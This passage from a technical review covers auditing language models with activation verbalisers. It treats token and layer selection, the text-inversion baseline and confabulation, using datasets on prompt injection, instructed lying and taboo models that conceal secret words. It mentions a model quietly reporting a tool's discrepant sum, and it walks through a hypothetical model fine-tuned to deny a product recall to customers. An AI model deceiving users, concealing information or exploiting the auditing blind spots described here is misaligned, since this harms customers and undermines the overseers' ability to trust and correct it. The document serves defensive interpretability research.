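| Activation | Change since the previous token at the last layer; change at the NLA's layer outside the dominant dimensions; length of the vector; size of its largest dimension; share of its squared length in a few dominant dimensions | 11 of 14 |

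The signals were weak overall. Their median AUROC was 0.584, after reversing those that pointed the wrong way, and the highest was 0.796. Their direction also depended on the threat. Relevant tokens tended to have low uncertainty in OpenPromptInjection, where the injected text is fluent and easy to predict, but high uncertainty in the taboo models, which have to avoid an obvious word. An auditor who guessed the wrong direction would do worse than one who chose tokens at random.

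A logistic regression that doesn't require running the target model usually worked better than the best single signal. It uses what Torrielli and colleagues call chat structure: the token's position, the length of the transcript, who wrote the passage, and whether the token belongs to the input, the reply or the formatting between them. Its AUROC was higher in 12 of the 14 combinations, and on Liars' Bench it scored 0.915 and 0.943, compared with 0.717 and 0.682 for the best single signal.

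This comparison probably favours chat structure, because the regression learned a set of weights from the judge's labels, while each signal used them only to choose between two directions. Each dataset also puts the threat in a fixed part of the conversation, but real attackers could put it elsewhere. An auditor with a new kind of transcript would have to explain and label some examples in full before training such a regression.

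AUROC can also be misleading here because an auditor reads only the top of the ranking. In seven of the ten combinations where relevant explanations were sparse, the best single signal's top-ranked token never had a relevant explanation. In most of these seven, that token was one that has extreme activation or attention values whatever the text is about, such as the first token in the transcript.

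Combining two signals avoided much of this problem. Torrielli and colleagues tried all 78 pairs with three weightings each, and the pairs they selected ranked tokens in new transcripts better than single signals did in every combination. With eight explanations per transcript, the pairs chosen for each dataset found relevant explanations 39% of the time in the ten sparse combinations, compared with 49% for chat structure and 19% for random choice.

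### A budget of 5% of the tokens

Torrielli and colleagues also measured how often a limited search finds anything. An audit of a transcript succeeds if at least one explanation is relevant. The table gives the success rate from explaining 5% of the tokens, as a share of the rate from explaining all of them:

| Dataset | Chat structure | Random tokens | Chat structure, three relevant explanations required |
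|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 0.995 | 0.761 | 0.785 |
| Taboo models | 0.958 | 0.594 | 0.568 |
| Tensor Trust | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Chat structure clearly helps on two of these datasets. On Tensor Trust, any selection works because most explanations count as relevant. Liars' Bench is the main exception, where chat structure reaches only 0.813. Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to evidence spread over the whole conversation, since whether a reply is deceptive depends on the system prompt, the earlier turns and the reply together.

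Requiring three relevant explanations is a sensible precaution against false ones, but it makes a small budget much less effective. The taboo transcripts have a median length of 74 tokens, so explaining 5% of the tokens gives about four explanations, three of which would have to be relevant. For short transcripts, a minimum number of explanations makes more sense than a percentage. The median length in every dataset was below 300 tokens, so it is unknown whether 5% is enough for transcripts with tens of thousands of tokens.

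The success rate also counts relevant explanations but not false alarms, so it doesn't measure how well an auditor could tell a threatening transcript from a harmless one. Of the relevant explanations for Llama on Liars' Bench, 85.5% came from transcripts whose system prompt told the model to lie, and 67.5% came from tokens in a system message. Many of them may therefore describe an instruction that the auditor could read directly. Probes trained on instructed deception have the same problem.

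Several results suggest that the tokens just before the reply are a good place to start. Activation oracles recovered secret words best from the token that opens the assistant's turn, and explanations about reward-model bias appeared most often at the same kind of token. On Liars' Bench, relevant explanations were more common at the formatting tokens before the reply than in the rest of the input (3.6% against 0.9% for Gemma-3-27B, and 4.2% against 2.2% for Llama). Activations at these tokens can reflect the whole prompt, and an auditor can examine them before the model has written anything.

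Explaining tokens at other positions can change the interpretation. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Explanations of the misreported answer referred to deception, but explanations of the tokens leading up to it did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. Someone who had explained only the answer token could easily have concluded that the model had planned the deception.

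### Does the description come from the activation?

A verbaliser can answer a question correctly by recovering only the prompt's text from the target model's activations, which researchers call text inversion. For example, if an activation contains enough of the prompt to recover the words "United States", the verbaliser can use its own knowledge to name the dollar as the currency.

Li and colleagues compared LatentQA and Patchscopes with a text-only baseline, a model that got the original prompt and the question but no activations. On Llama 3, the baseline and LatentQA both averaged 0.64 over six kinds of fact, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. On Ministral, which also has 8 billion parameters, the baseline scored 0.68, LatentQA 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. They also trained a model to reconstruct the prompts from activations at layer 15 of Llama 3. Answering from these imperfect reconstructions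 again gave an average of 0.64.

The text is enough to answer the benchmark's questions, so these results can't show whether the verbalisers ignore what the target model has computed. The same applies to the tests of known information that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for NLAs. They acknowledge that a model given the full text would probably do well on all of these tests.

A fairer test needs facts that only the target model has. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on invented people with invented attributes, such as a favourite food, then gave it prompts about them. Neither Patchscopes nor LatentQA recovered a single attribute from its activations. The researchers also paired a verbaliser that had learned such facts with a target that hadn't. The verbaliser still gave correct answers between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the method and the attribute. It must have supplied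 them itself, although some were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the first kind of test with activation oracles and their own set of invented people, whose attributes were ordinary foods, sports and countries. The prompts contained only a name. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training set, and it reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. This is evidence that broader training helps a verbaliser read something beyond the text, though accuracy remained modest. The activations may not contain much more, because the fine-tuned models were close to chance when asked yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

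The secret-word test by Torrielli and colleagues is more convincing. They used twelve taboo models, made by training each of the four base models separately to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". The NLAs were trained only on the base models. The user's message and the formatting were identical for all three versions of a base model. Across that text, explanations included the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. Text inversion can't explain this difference, because the three versions read the same text.

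This design works because it changes only the target model and keeps the text and the verbaliser the same. But it is an imperfect imitation of real concealment. Training a model to hint at one word may leave an unusually strong trace, an objection Casademunt and colleagues raised against such models. The researchers also knew which words to look for. Someone who didn't would have to notice the word among everything else in the explanations, most of which didn't contain it.

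### False claims and missing ones

Even a description that depends on the activation may contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call these confabulations and studied them by checking claims about the input text. In one example, an NLA's explanation of a passage on Korean historical records included a source that doesn't appear in the passage. Such errors were common, and longer training didn't make them rarer.

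Some patterns help separate true claims from false ones. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names or alleged quotations. Claims that recurred over several of the last ten tokens were also more likely to be true, so it is worth explaining neighbouring tokens as well as scattered ones. Deleting a true claim usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. These checks concern what the text contains, and they may not work as well for claims about what the model believes or intends.

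Another problem with activation oracles is that the questions put to them suggest an answer. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles often guess when they have little information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and saw scores change by as much as 10% when they reworded a question slightly. An NLA gets no question, so an unexpected but specific theme in its explanations is stronger evidence than the same theme in an oracle's reply to a leading question.

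When a verbaliser doesn't mention a concept, the reason is harder to determine. The concept may be absent, or the layer may be wrong, as with the motive behind the chocolate recipes. The verbaliser may also lack the knowledge to name the concept, or the concept may take up too little of the activation to affect the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, even if a probe can detect it. If a probe finds a property that a verbaliser doesn't mention, the probe's result should therefore count for more.

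### A plan for selecting activations

The methods in this and earlier sections can be combined into a plan, although no study has tested the whole sequence:

| Step | How well tested |
|---|---|
| Shortlist layers where a probe transfers to new topics | Tested for probes; using it to choose a verbaliser's layer is inference |
| Prefer layers where patching changes the answer | Supported by the rhyme and reward-model cases, but not by a systematic comparison |
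| Explain control layers outside the shortlist | Inference |
| Rank tokens by chat structure | Tested on four models and short transcripts |
| Add random tokens | Tested as an alternative; mixing them with ranked tokens is inference |
| Compare with a text-only baseline | Tested for Patchscopes and LatentQA |
| Run the same text through a differently trained copy of the model | Tested with secret words |
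| Explain about 5% of tokens | Tested for finding one relevant explanation; weaker when evidence is spread out |

Suppose a company has fine-tuned an 80-layer model on documents about a product recall, and an auditor suspects that the model denies the recall to customers. The auditor has 50 transcripts of about 600 tokens each and the original model, which had no training data about the recall. A probe for the recall transfers well in layers 30 to 60. Its training data include cases where the truth and the prescribed answer differ, so that it doesn't confuse the two. Patching layers 25 to 45 changes the model's answer. The most promising layers are therefore 30 to 45, where the two ranges overlap.

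An activation oracle trained at the usual three depths can read layers 20, 40 and 60. Layer 40 is the natural choice, and the other two are controls. Neither method found much at layer 20, and at layer 60 the recall is decodable but no longer affects the answer. If descriptions mention the recall equally often at all three layers, they give no reason to prefer layer 40, and the auditor should suspect that the oracle is answering from the text. An NLA for this model would probably read a layer near 53, outside the range where patching worked, so the auditor could conclude little if its descriptions didn't mention the recall.

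With a 5% budget of 30 tokens per transcript, the auditor could choose 20 by chat structure, including a few neighbouring tokens just before the reply, and 10 at random. If only 2% of tokens have relevant descriptions, the ten random tokens from a transcript will include no relevant ones about 82% of the time, so a single transcript's random sample provides little evidence. Over all 50 transcripts, the 500 random tokens should include about ten relevant ones, enough to estimate roughly how common they are and whether they occur in places that the ranking misses. At three layers, this would take 4,500 descriptions instead of the 90,000 needed to cover every token.

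How to interpret the result depends on the baselines. Suppose the descriptions at layer 40 mention the recall for 20 of the 50 transcripts. If a model that answers the same question from the text alone mentions it for 18, the activations have added little. If the text-only model mentions it for 3, and the oracle mentions it for 1 when given the original model's activations for the same texts, the descriptions very likely reflect something that the fine-tuning changed.

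The auditor should set aside some transcripts before trying any layers, because picking the layer with the most striking descriptions creates the same selection bias as picking the best of many probes. A claim that is supported by the set-aside transcripts is still a hypothesis about why the model denies the recall. The auditor can test it by changing the relevant activations and checking whether the model's answers to customers change as predicted.
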